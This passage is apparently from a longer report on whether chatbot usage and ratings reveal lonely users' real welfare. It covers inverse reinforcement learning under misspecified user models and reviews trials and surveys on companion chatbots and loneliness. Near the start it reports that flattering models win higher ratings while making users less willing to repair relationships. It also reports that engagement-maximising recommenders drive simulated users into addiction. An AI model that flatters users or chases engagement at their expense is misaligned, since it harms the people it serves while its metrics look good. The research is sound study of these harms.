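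Later research tested flattery more directly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues reported that people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. If Ruth had quarrelled with Ana, such a chatbot could earn higher ratings and more visits while making a reconciliation less likely, so both measures would be misleading signs of lasting connection.

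A company could measure its influence on users by keeping a random group of them on a version it never tunes. The difference between this group and everyone else would show the total effect of the tuning, including habits built up over months. The company would still need to record something besides engagement and ratings, such as how often people in each group saw their friends. It would also have to set up the group before tuning began, since users who had already spent six months forming habits on a tuned version couldn't serve as an untouched comparison.

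### Simulated users with a known reward

With real people, nobody can check an inferred reward against the true one. In a simulation, researchers write the reward themselves. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, simulated users who move between healthy activities, brief or prolonged social media use, and its after-effects. Each user values an action by combining two estimates:

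Q = βQ_MB + (1 − β)Q_MF.

Q_MB comes from planning ahead, Q_MF comes from habit, and β sets the balance between them. A brief session has a 50% chance of turning into a long one, which can lead to penalties later. Because the researchers know the rewards, they can work out the best long-term policy. They call a user "addicted" when the user chooses short-term reward too often to follow that policy.

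The researchers compared recommenders in 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user. When the recommender tried only to maximise engagement, most users who found nearly all content addictive became addicted, while users who found little of it addictive gradually left the platform. The researchers then added a second module that is rewarded when users avoid content and penalised when they stay too long. This reduced addiction, but many users eventually left. Letting both modules learn from every interaction produced more stable, balanced use.

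The second module works because its designers have already decided that long sessions are bad. The simulated users were built so that this is true, but the same module would push away the Ruth who wants a long talk and benefits from it. The researchers also acknowledge that their data are synthetic and their users simplified.

Livella and colleagues did not try to infer the users' rewards, but their simulation would be a good way to test whether this is possible. An analyst could estimate the rewards from the addicted users' choices alone, assuming noisy rationality, and compare the estimates with the rewards in the code. Switching off the engagement-maximising module for a random subset of users would then show how much closer the estimates come without it. The analyst could also give the method the wrong value of β, which sets the balance between planning and habit, and measure how much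 the error distorts the estimates.

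## How errors in the user model change the inferred objective

Even a good experiment would give the analyst only a rough estimate of Ruth's craving, and the rest of his user model will be rough too. Some of these errors barely change the inferred reward and others reverse it, so whether he can still recover what she wants depends on which errors his model contains.

### A range for craving gives a range for benefit

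In the sixth month, the log-odds of Ruth opening the chatbot are 2. In the simplest model that includes craving,

observed log-odds = welfare difference + craving,

where the welfare difference is how much better an evening with the chatbot is for her than one with Ana. Suppose the analyst knows only that her craving lies between 1 and 3 units. The welfare difference then lies between 2 − 1 = +1 and 2 − 3 = −1, so he can't tell which of the two is better for her.

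More evenings of data barely narrow this range.

| Evenings observed | 95% interval for the log-odds | Range for the welfare difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.4 to 2.6 | −1.6 to 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 1.93 to 2.05 | −1.07 to 1.05 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.99 to 2.00 | −1.01 to 1.00 |

The extra evenings remove sampling error but leave the two units of uncertainty about craving. Putting probabilities on the range doesn't help either. If the analyst starts by treating every craving between 1 and 3 as equally likely, and has no view about the welfare difference, he will put the chance that the chatbot is better for Ruth at 50% however long he watches. To learn the sign of the welfare difference, he needs evidence that her craving is above 2 or evidence that it is below 2. A study that narrowed it to between 2.5 and 3 would show that Ana is better for her.

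### Errors that leave the answer intact

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which wrong assumptions do no harm to reward inference. In their set-up, a person's reward function produces her behaviour through one planner, but the analyst, who has unlimited data, assumes a different one. Skalse and Abate ask whether the reward function he infers is still guaranteed to agree with the true one. By their weaker standard, the two reward functions agree if they make the same policies optimal. By the stronger standard, they agree only if they rank all policies in the same order.

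An analyst who assumes noisy rationality meets the weaker standard as long as the person takes the best action most often in every state and takes every other action at least sometimes. The person's mistakes can otherwise follow any pattern. The analyst meets the stronger standard only if he is wrong about nothing except the value of β, because a wrong β scales every comparison by the same factor. A model that assumes people always choose optimally tolerates no error.

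The weaker guarantee covers a good deal of ordinary behaviour, since people usually do more of what suits them. It also covers Ruth if the chatbot is 1 unit better for her than Ana and craving adds 1 more, because the naive calculation doubles the benefit but still identifies the better option. If Ana is 1 unit better and craving adds 3 to the chatbot, Ruth mostly picks the worse option and the guarantee does not apply. So the analyst can rely on it only if he already knows that what Ruth does most is best for her.

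### Small errors with large effects

Under those results, two reward functions are either equivalent or not. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how far apart they are. A plain numerical distance would be misleading, because reward gaps of 0.05 and −0.05 between the chatbot and Ana are numerically close but lead to opposite advice, while gaps of 2 and 200 lead to the same advice. The paper's measure first removes potentials and other changes that can't affect the ranking of policies, then scales the reward functions to the same size. It runs from 0, when two reward functions rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders.

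On this measure, a small error in the observed behaviour can lead to almost the largest possible error in the reward. This holds for every user model in which behaviour varies continuously with reward, including noisy rationality. For example, when Ruth is nearly indifferent, a gap of 0.05 means that she opens the chatbot on just over 51% of evenings, and a gap of −0.05 means just under 49%, so an error of 2.5 percentage points is enough to confuse the two.

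That result is less alarming than it sounds, because Ruth loses at most 0.05 units an evening if one of these two versions of her is mistaken for the other. The measure scores the mistake as a complete reversal because it does not account for how much is at stake.

Errors about how much Ruth discounts the future can do her more harm. Suppose each evening with the chatbot takes 0.2 units of friendship from every later evening. With a discount factor of 0.9, those losses add up to 0.2 × 0.9/0.1 = 1.8 units. If the chatbot is 3.8 units more appealing tonight, its overall advantage is 2, and Ruth opens it on 88% of evenings, as usual. An analyst who knows the 3.8 and the correct discount factor can work backwards to the 0.2. But if he assumes a discount factor of 0.99, he divides the same 1.8 units by 99 instead of 9 and gets 0.018. He concludes that Ruth cares less than a tenth as much about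 the friendship as she does. Skalse and Abate point out that estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

In their earlier paper, they expected a nearly correct discount factor to give a nearly correct reward, but the later paper proves that this isn't guaranteed. However small the error, for some reward functions the distance between the inferred and true rewards is about 0.5, which means they are almost unrelated. The proof uses potentials, which cancel out exactly under the right discount factor but leave a remainder under a wrong one.

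In the earlier example, Ruth's potential was 10 when her friendship was warm, and an evening with the chatbot gave the friendship a one-in-five chance of lapsing. If the analyst's discount factor is off by 0.01, the remainder shifts the comparison between her two options tonight by 0.01 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.02 units, which hardly matters. If the potential were 10,000, the shift would be 20 units, ten times the gap he is trying to explain.

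Few people are likely to have a potential of 10,000, so an analyst may avoid the worst cases by considering only realistic reward functions. Skalse and Abate suggest such restrictions, but warn that the analyst must be sure the true reward function satisfies them. They prove the same kind of result for the transition rule, so slightly misjudging how readily Ana drifts away can also badly distort the inferred reward.

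### When the error stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) were more hopeful. They also found that small errors in the human model can, in the worst case, produce large errors in the inferred reward, but they identified conditions under which the reward error stays in proportion to the model error. One such condition is strong log-concavity, which requires the fit to worsen at some minimum rate as the candidate reward moves away from the best-fitting one.

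For example, if we model Ruth's choice between her two options as noisily rational, the fit worsens at a rate that depends on P(1 − P), where P is the share of her evenings she spends with the chatbot.

| Chatbot's share of evenings | P(1 − P) | Change in the inferred gap if the share is 1 point lower |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 88% | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.70 |

The more one-sided her behaviour becomes, the more a small error matters, and a service tuned for return visits pushes behaviour in that direction.

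Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues leave open whether strong log-concavity holds in typical cases. The analysis also assumes a single best-fitting reward function, which potentials usually rule out, and uses the plain numerical distance. A simpler limitation for Ruth is that an error proportional to a large mistake is still large. An analyst who leaves out 3 units of craving will be wrong about her welfare by 3 units.

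### The right kind of discounting is not enough

A more realistic model of how a person plans can leave the analyst knowing less. If Ruth is noisily rational and discounts rewards by the same fraction for each day of delay, an analyst with unlimited data can at least determine which policy is best for her in her present circumstances. If she discounts hyperbolically, which fits people's behaviour better, the analyst may not be able to determine even that.

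Her preferences can reverse, as they did when she planned to call Ana and then opened the chatbot at nine. It is therefore unclear whether the best policy for her is the one she prefers beforehand or the one she prefers at the time.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* builds several user models that differ on this point, and proves that behaviour generally isn't enough to identify the correct optimal policy for people who discount non-exponentially. This holds even when the analyst has the right model and unlimited data, so he would need something else, such as Ruth's own account of which plans she stands by.

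### A perfect fit to the wrong model

A noisily rational user model almost never fits behaviour badly, even when it is wrong, so an analyst can't rely on poor fit to reveal the error. He can reproduce Ruth's behaviour exactly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of the fraction of the time she takes it and ignoring future rewards. Her rewards would then be ln 0.88 ≈ −0.13 for the chatbot and ln 0.12 ≈ −2.12 for Ana, the same gap of about 2 as before.

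*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses this fact to simplify the computation. It distinguishes the model-implied reward, which fits the behaviour under the assumed planner and a chosen normalisation, from the structural reward, which the person actually has. If the planner is right, the model-implied reward is enough to compare policies in the same environment, even when potentials leave the structural reward uncertain. If the planner is wrong, the model-implied reward still fits the behaviour but may not match the structural reward. Ruth's model-implied reward is 2 units higher for the chatbot whether or not her evenings with it are good for her.

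### Allowing people to fall short of their best

An analyst can assume an upper limit on how much reward people lose through their mistakes, without modelling the mistakes in detail. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the analyst can state this limit for each person observed. The analyst then keeps every reward function under which nobody's behaviour falls short of the best possible by more than their limit. These functions form the feasible reward set, which can only shrink as the analyst adds people.

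For Ruth, the declared limit largely determines the answer. The two rewards are scaled so that neither is negative and they add up to 1. If Ana is better by g, Ruth's shortfall is 0.88g, because she misses out on g on 88% of evenings.

| Declared limit on Ruth's shortfall | Largest possible advantage of Ana over the chatbot |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 0.88 | 1.00 (nothing excluded) |

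An analyst who assumes that Ruth chooses what is best for her will conclude that Ana can be, at most, slightly better for her than what she chose instead. If the analyst allows that a strong craving may have driven her choices, those choices don't rule out any answer about how much better Ana is.

Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees about how close the feasible set comes to the reward functions that would make the best behaviour optimal. Under the first, the error is at most the distance between observed and best behaviour plus the declared limit. If contacting Ana every evening is best, someone who does so on 98% of evenings is at a distance of 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04. Ruth, who does so on 12%, is at a distance of 0.88 + 0.88 = 1.76. No error can exceed 1 on this scale, so the guarantee, though strong for people who hardly need help, is worthless for someone as heavily addicted as Ruth.

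The second guarantee requires enough variety among the people observed to rule out each wrong reward function, and declared limits that almost equal people's true shortfalls. It doesn't require anyone's behaviour to be close to the best. To set Ruth's limit that precisely, the analyst would already have to know how much worse off the chatbot makes her. The method also assumes that everyone has the same reward function, which is reasonable for robot operators doing one task but much less so for lonely people who may want different things from an evening.

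### What different conditions can and cannot reveal

Watching the same person under different conditions resolves one kind of ambiguity. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that an analyst who knows the planner can recover rewards up to a constant from two environments with sufficiently different transition rules.

In the example with potentials, Ruth opened the chatbot on 88% of evenings (log-odds of 2) when neglect might cost her Ana's friendship. One version of her would have opened it on 98% (log-odds of 3.8) if Ana never drifted away. The analyst can infer that the chatbot is 3.8 units more appealing on the night, and that concern for the friendship offsets 1.8 of those units. The analyst could not infer either figure from the first record alone.

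Conditions are hard to arrange, so it helps to choose them well. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) describes a method that first tries each available environment in turn. Once its reward estimate is reliable enough, the method picks the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn a reward that worked equally well across environments. An analyst studying Ruth might observe a week when Ana is abroad and expects no calls, rather than another ordinary Tuesday.

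The main guarantee from Villin and colleagues assumes that the person chooses optimally, apart from a known amount of randomness. If the person falls short of this, the guarantee allows additional error in proportion to the shortfall. More demonstrations reduce the rest of the error but not this addition, so the guarantee, like the first one from Kim and colleagues, is weakest for the users who cause most concern.

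Suppose craving adds the same amount in both of Ruth's conditions. The 3.8 units could then be all enjoyment, or 0.8 units of enjoyment and 3 of craving. Subtracting the 1.8 units for the friendship leaves the chatbot 2 units better for her in the first case and 1 unit worse in the second. Both accounts predict 88% and 98%. If Ruth pursued the opposite of what she wants, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, her behaviour would also match these accounts in both conditions, and in any others the analyst could devise.

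Conditions that change the craving itself, such as an evening with the phone in another room, are more promising, but only if the analyst can assume that they don't affect her enjoyment.

### Mistaken beliefs that look like preferences

Ruth may prefer Ana's company and feel no craving, yet still open the chatbot on 88% of evenings because she expects Ana to brush her off. People's choices depend on what they think will happen as well as on what they want, so a record of choices reflects both.

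In an invented example, a warm conversation with Ana is worth 5 units more to Ruth than an evening with the chatbot, and a brush-off is worth 5 units less. Ruth thinks Ana will be warm only 30% of the time, so she expects contacting Ana to be worth 2 units less than the chatbot (0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 5 = −2), and the record shows her choosing the chatbot. In fact Ana is warm 80% of the time, so contacting her would be worth 3 units more on average (0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3).

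Economists often assume that people's beliefs match the true odds, an assumption known as rational expectations. If an analyst assumes this about Ruth and knows how much a brush-off hurts, he must solve 0.8w − 0.2 × 5 = −2 for w, the value of a warm conversation, which gives w = −1.25. He will conclude that Ruth prefers the chatbot even to a warm conversation with her friend, when she would much rather have the conversation.

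Rawat and Rust describe how Anderson and colleagues used professional tennis players' behaviour to infer what they believe about how serve direction affects their chance of winning. The researchers could reasonably assume that a server wants to win the game, so they knew the reward, and they restricted the form the beliefs could take. Ruth's evenings have no such clear goal, and an analyst who doesn't know what she wants can't infer her expectations this way.

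He can ask her, though. If she says that Ana would probably be cold and her call history shows otherwise, he has found a mistake without assuming anything about her tastes. He could then show her the history. If she came to believe the true odds, the chatbot's share of her evenings would fall from 88% to about 5%. If she likes the chatbot better or craves it, seeing the history should change little. This is a better test than most tests for craving, because he can compare her belief with a fact about Ana.

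The test may still fail if Ruth explains the evidence away. She contacts Ana on 12 evenings in 100, and about ten of those calls go well, so if she expects constant rejection, she must have kept expecting it after some good conversations. She may think Ana was only being polite. A chatbot that sympathises with this view could help sustain it, and the feedback would then be changing what she expects but not what she wants.

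### Acting on a range of rewards

An analyst who knows only that the welfare difference lies between −1 and +1 can still judge some actions. He can calculate each action's effect at both ends of the range and reject any that might leave Ruth worse off. Suppose first that her errors are random, as noisy rationality assumes. Compared with leaving things as they are, her welfare over 100 evenings would change as follows.

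| Action | If the chatbot is 1 unit better for her | If Ana is 1 unit better for her |
|---|---|---|
| Lock the app, so that she contacts Ana every evening | −88 | +88 |
| Send more prompts, so that she opens the chatbot on 95 evenings | +7 | −7 |
| Remove whatever adds to her craving | −15 | +61 |

All three actions could harm her, by very different amounts. Removing the craving leaves her 15 units worse off in the first case because her evenings with Ana count as errors in the model, and she spends more evenings with Ana once the craving is gone. But economists would assume that she has reasons for those evenings that the analyst can't see. Under that assumption, removing the craving makes her better off in both cases, by about 7 and 83 units, and the action passes. So the analyst needs to test each action against a range of user models as well as a range of rewards.

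Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, apply similar reasoning to predicting what an AI agent will do in a new setting. An observer can rule out a decision only if some alternative is better under every world model consistent with the agent's past behaviour. In one example, a medical AI has learned the exact effects of two treatments. Patients then start taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two models of the disease fit everything the AI has seen but favour different treatments for these patients, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Similarly, a range of possible rewards for Ruth can be too wide to be useful.

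But a range that is too narrow may exclude the true value. If her craving had been 3.5 units, Ana would be 1.5 units better for her, and an action that looked safe down to −1 might not be safe. The analyst should set the range from evidence about craving and beliefs, and widen it when that evidence comes from people unlike her.

Some actions don't depend on whose company is better for Ruth at nine o'clock. For example, the chatbot could remind her at six that she hasn't answered Ana's message and leave the rest of her evening alone. The reminder is worth sending if, under every plausible reward function, a short reply is worth more to Ruth than the effort of writing it. If she dreads hearing from Ana under any of them, that condition fails, and the chatbot should ask whether she wants such reminders before sending any.

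## Do lonely users' usage and preferences track their wellbeing?

The analyst could set his range for how much Ruth benefits by looking at how other people fare with chatbots. If people who use a chatbot more, or like it more, reliably end up less lonely, then her 88 evenings are a good sign. Several trials and surveys, some with thousands of participants, provide evidence on this.

A survey that correlates chatbot use with loneliness doesn't show whether use tracks benefit, meaning how much better or worse off a person is than they would have been without the chatbot. Heavy users could be lonelier than light users even if all of them benefit, because loneliness gave them a reason to start. Similarly, people who take a lot of painkillers are in more pain than people who take none, even though the painkillers work. A trial that gives a chatbot to some people and not to others measures the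 average benefit, but few trials have checked whether heavier users benefit more.

### Assigned conditions and chosen minutes

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI collected both kinds of evidence in one trial (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Participants decided how long to keep talking, and their individual averages ranged from 1 to 28 minutes a day.

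The table gives regression coefficients for people's scores in the fourth week, adjusted for their scores at the start. The loneliness scale runs from 1 to 4 and the other two from 1 to 5.

| | Loneliness | Emotional dependence on the chatbot | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned a neutral voice instead of text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Assigned an engaging voice instead of text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
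| Assigned personal topics instead of a free choice | 0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Chose to spend more time each day | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

People who chose to talk to ChatGPT for longer ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less with other people (−0.05). This doesn't show that the extra time caused these outcomes. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week would probably have talked to ChatGPT more and felt lonelier by the fourth week, whatever ChatGPT wrote.

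Even the effects of the assigned conditions may be biased, because Fang and colleagues adjusted them for the time people spent talking, which the conditions themselves affected. People with the engaging voice talked for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for people with text. At six minutes a day, the adjustment therefore compares typical voice users with unusually keen text users. If unusually keen people tend to be lonelier, this makes the voice look better than it is. If extra minutes make people lonelier, the adjustment also leaves out that part of the voice's effect.

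The trial also can't show whether ChatGPT helped people overall. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the four weeks, but every group used a chatbot, so the season could explain both changes. Most participants had never used a companion chatbot, and five minutes a day is far less than Ruth's hour.

### Relief within a session

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) did include people who used no chatbot. One experiment randomly assigned people to 15 minutes of different activities. Among the 54 who talked to an AI companion, loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 on a 100-point scale, a drop of 0.25 standard deviations. It fell by about as much among the 46 who talked to another participant. People who watched YouTube showed no significant change, and people who did nothing became lonelier.

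A longer trial tested whether the relief lasts. For a week, 314 people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day and rated their loneliness before and after, while a control group of 362 only rated theirs, once a day. The companion group felt less lonely after each day's session than before it, by an average of 5.9 points, or 0.2 standard deviations. On most days they were also significantly less lonely after a session than the control group.

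But the control group's loneliness fell too, by about 1.4 points a day. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the daily check-ins may have felt caring. Their regression coefficients imply that loneliness before each session fell at almost the same rate in the chatbot group, by about 1.35 points a day. So the companion made people feel better by the end of a session, but there is no sign that using it left them less lonely the next day.

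A further experiment with 1,381 people compared different kinds of chatbot. A caring companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points in 15 minutes and an unemotional assistant by 2.1, while a bot limited to grammar, sums and unit conversion had no effect. People felt much more "heard" by the companion, and this accounted for more of the difference than how competent the chatbot seemed.

De Freitas and colleagues also offer the best evidence that engagement tracks wellbeing. In the week-long trial, each extra message was associated with 0.08 points more relief, or 1.6 points for 20 extra messages. A message count would be informative whether writing more brought relief or relief kept people writing. However, the result was exploratory and only just reached statistical significance. The researchers also fixed the sessions at 15 minutes, whereas Ruth can stay long after she has had enough, when further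 messages no longer mean what they did in the trial.

### Three weeks of Replika

In a trial of Replika, a popular commercial companion chatbot, any lasting benefit was too small to detect. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to use Replika or play online word games for at least 10 minutes a day. After 21 days, among the 155 people who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness (measured on the 20-item UCLA scale) or social health (measured by a questionnaire about matters such as belonging to a community).

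A trial of this size would miss a true difference of 0.3 standard deviations about half the time, so it could easily have missed an effect as large as the relief De Freitas and colleagues measured. The Replika group did report a stronger wish for company, support and someone to talk to after one week and again after two, at about 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.5 in the games group, but the difference had gone by the third week. Replika may have made people want more company, or left a need unmet.

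The trial is more informative about people's own opinions. Participants who attributed more human qualities to Replika, such as consciousness and feelings, were much more likely to say that it had helped their social interactions and their relationships with family and friends (the correlation was 0.61 after the first week and 0.71 after the third). But Guingrich and Graziano found no significant relationship between seeing Replika as human and scores on the social health questionnaire. If Ruth told the analyst that her chatbot had been good for her friendships, he would learn something about how she sees the chatbot but perhaps little about her friendships.

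### Whether liking the chatbot tracks benefit

*Confiding in AI* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, analyses 36,027 conversational turns from 52 of the Replika users in the same trial. It codes the chatbot's messages in 16 ways and the users' messages in 28, then compares the codes with how much the users liked the chatbot and how their wellbeing changed.

How much people liked Replika did not correlate with their wellbeing. Those who liked it more tended to describe it in closer terms and praise it, but they also expressed more distress, criticised themselves more and dwelt more on negative thoughts. A largely different set of signs of distress was associated with worsening self-esteem, social health and loneliness. If this pattern is real, the conversations that distressed users like are a poor guide to which users are getting worse.

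Each person contributed about 700 turns but only one change in wellbeing, so the sample size for this question is 52. At that size, an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.27 and 0.27. The thesis is reasonable evidence against a strong link, but it doesn't rule out a modest one in either direction. Results for the individual codes need even more caution because there are 44 of them. If the analysis compared each code with four outcomes, about nine of the 176 comparisons would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance unless it corrected for multiple comparisons.

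The correlation may also be missing because three weeks of Replika hardly affected anyone's wellbeing. In that case, the changes in people's scores mostly came from the rest of their lives, so we wouldn't expect them to correlate with how much people liked the chatbot.

Kirk and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they randomly varied the chatbot's character in trials with 3,534 participants. People found the chatbot most appealing, and became most attached to it, when it was moderately relationship-seeking rather than strongly so or not at all. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health, even though people became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A company that chose the version people liked best would have made its chatbot more attractive without improving its users' wellbeing, at least within a month.

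### Compared with another person

Ruth chooses between the chatbot and Ana at nine o'clock, so the analyst wants a trial that compares a chatbot with a person over more than 15 minutes. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes one, led by the psychologist Ruo-Ning Li. It randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text another new student every day for two weeks, talk to a supportive chatbot or write a one-sentence journal entry. The chatbot did no better than the journal, and only the students who texted a peer became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

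This is some evidence that a lonely person who could text either a person or a chatbot would gain more from texting the person. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that the paired students had met briefly face to face, and that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Both could have favoured the human partner. The trial also gave each student someone willing to text back, which a lonely person may not have. If Ana rarely answered, Ruth's alternative to the chatbot might be closer to the journal than to the trial's human partner.

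### Taking the chatbot away

The trials described so far gave people a chatbot to use. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead tested how chatbots affect people who already use them, by having them stop. The study randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, using software that blocked more than 30 assistants.

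Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that stopped for two weeks, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. This group also saw more people in person (0.18 standard deviations) and felt better supported (0.10). Among the 442 people who answered a further survey two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Their general mood and emotional wellbeing did not change significantly, so an analyst who measured only mood would have missed the benefit.

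These people mostly weren't using ChatGPT for company. About 84% said they used it most for productivity, and only 3% of the topics in their conversations were relationships or personal reflection. About 8% of those who took the long break described turning to friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. A companion chatbot might displace more human contact than this, because it offers what people go to friends for, or less, if its users had nobody to ask.

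Zhao and colleagues checked whether the break did more for people who had been using AI for longer each day. They found no such link (coefficient 0.002), so the analyst could not have reliably inferred from daily minutes how much ChatGPT was helping or harming each person.

That null result is uncertain, because the reported p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.09 either way, nearly as large as the average effect, and because people estimated their own daily use. The break did reduce loneliness more among people with older ChatGPT accounts. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI may become more embedded in people's routines over the years. But people chose when to sign up, and early adopters may differ from other users in many ways.

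The sample may also leave out people like Ruth, because participants had to accept $40 a week to stop using AI. Someone with a strong craving, or someone whose chatbot was doing her a lot of good, might have refused.

### What people use the chatbot for

An average over all users can hide opposite patterns. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,131 adult Character.AI users and found that people who used it more intensively reported higher wellbeing overall. But people who used it mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing (coefficient −0.48, 95% interval −0.70 to −0.25). The pattern for intensity reversed in this group, since the association with lower wellbeing was stronger among those who used the chatbot intensively or confided in it a lot.

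Few of the people surveyed named companionship as their main reason for use, so a company that correlated use with wellbeing across all its customers would learn mostly about people who came for entertainment. If it applied the result to Ruth, it would probably be wrong about whether more use goes with better or worse wellbeing.

Conversations can reveal what a person is using the chatbot for, which session counts can't. The researchers also obtained 4,664 chat sessions from 237 of the participants and used language models to sort them by topic. People sought emotional or social support in about 80% of the sessions, far more than their stated reasons would suggest. Some of this was role play, though, so the feelings a character expressed may not have been the user's own.

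This survey measured people only once, so it can't show that companionship use lowered anyone's wellbeing. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use the chatbot for companionship, and such people tend to have lower wellbeing anyway.

Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots, also at a single point in time. How often people used a chatbot did not correlate significantly with loneliness, and session length did not directly predict it. A model that also included personality, social network size and problematic use explained about half of the variation in loneliness. Longer sessions were associated with more problematic use, which was in turn associated with greater loneliness. This link is less informative than it sounds, because questionnaires on problematic use partly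 measure harm to the person's life.

The researchers then used clustering to sort the 404 people into seven types. Among users with similar habits, some had gained social confidence, while others seemed at risk of further isolation. This supports treating users differently, but the types are provisional. Loneliness was one of the things that defined them, so some types would be expected to be lonelier than others. The researchers also chose seven partly because the resulting groups were easy to interpret, and another sample might divide differently.

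Ruth would be unusual in this sample. MIT Media Lab's *Supportive?* reports that only 15% of the surveyed users logged on every day, and more than 90% said their sessions lasted less than an hour. There is even less evidence about some other groups, such as older adults. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combined three randomised trials of chatbots and social robots, with 190 participants in total. It estimated that the agents reduced loneliness by 0.67 standard deviations, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 2.57 to an increase of 1.23, so the true effect could be a large reduction or a large increase.

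### Whether loneliness or use comes first

Reverse causation can make a helpful chatbot look harmful. Suppose that on bad evenings Ruth's loneliness is 60 out of 100, and an hour with the chatbot lowers it to 54. On good evenings it is 30, and she doesn't use the app. An analyst who compares her loneliness at bedtime finds 54 with the chatbot and 30 without, and concludes that the chatbot makes her 24 points lonelier. In fact, it makes her 6 points less lonely on the evenings she uses it.

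Following people over time can show which change came first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. The results depended on how they measured loneliness. With a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their use of social chatbots later became lonelier. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later increased their use, but the researchers found no significant effect of chatbot use on later connection.

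Both directions may be real. A single question could pick up a passing mood that the broader measure averages out, in which case chatbot use might temporarily affect how isolated someone feels without changing their social life. But the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* notes that this was an exploratory study. A result that changes with the questionnaire shouldn't carry much weight until someone repeats it. The order of events also doesn't establish what caused what, since losing a job in March could raise someone's chatbot use in April and their loneliness in July.

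Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, tried to get closer to an experiment by using Reddit posts. They identified 3,451 people who wrote about "my Replika" or "my Rep", and collected their posts from the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum. They matched these Replika users with similar Reddit users, including users of general chatbots such as ChatGPT, users of voice assistants, and people who had posted about neither. They compared how much each group's language changed.

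The Replika users' language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts increased relative to the others', as did their expressions of grief and the attention they paid to other people. Comparing changes removes lasting differences between the groups, such as a generally gloomy writing style, but not the effects of events in someone's life around the time they turned to Replika. A person who downloaded it after a bereavement would probably have written more about grief and loneliness that year anyway, and the rise in expressions of grief makes this explanation hard to dismiss.

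The dates are also uncertain, since people may use Replika for months before posting about it. Joining a forum where others discuss loneliness could also change what a person writes without changing how they feel. The 18 users the researchers interviewed said they valued the emotional validation and the chance to rehearse social situations, but some said they came to rely on the chatbot too much or withdrew from other people.

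### Relief tonight and cost next year

The trials and the surveys conflict less if a chatbot relieves loneliness for an evening but adds to it over months. In a hypothetical case, each session makes Ruth 6 points less lonely until bedtime, but neglecting her friendships that evening permanently adds 0.1 points to her loneliness. After 60 sessions, she starts each evening 6 points lonelier than she would have been without the chatbot, and a session only brings her back to that level. After 100, she goes to bed 4 points lonelier than if she had never installed it. A survey before and after each session would still show 6 points of relief every night.

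A week-long trial could not detect a harm this small. Seven sessions would add 0.7 points, or about 0.02 standard deviations on the scale that De Freitas and colleagues used. None of the trials described above kept people on a chatbot for more than four weeks, so the evidence for later harm comes from observational studies.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by many of the researchers behind the Character.AI survey, followed companion users for longer than the other studies did. It surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. People who used the platform more intensively at the start tended to be doing so a year later, and by then they also used it more for companionship and confided in it more.

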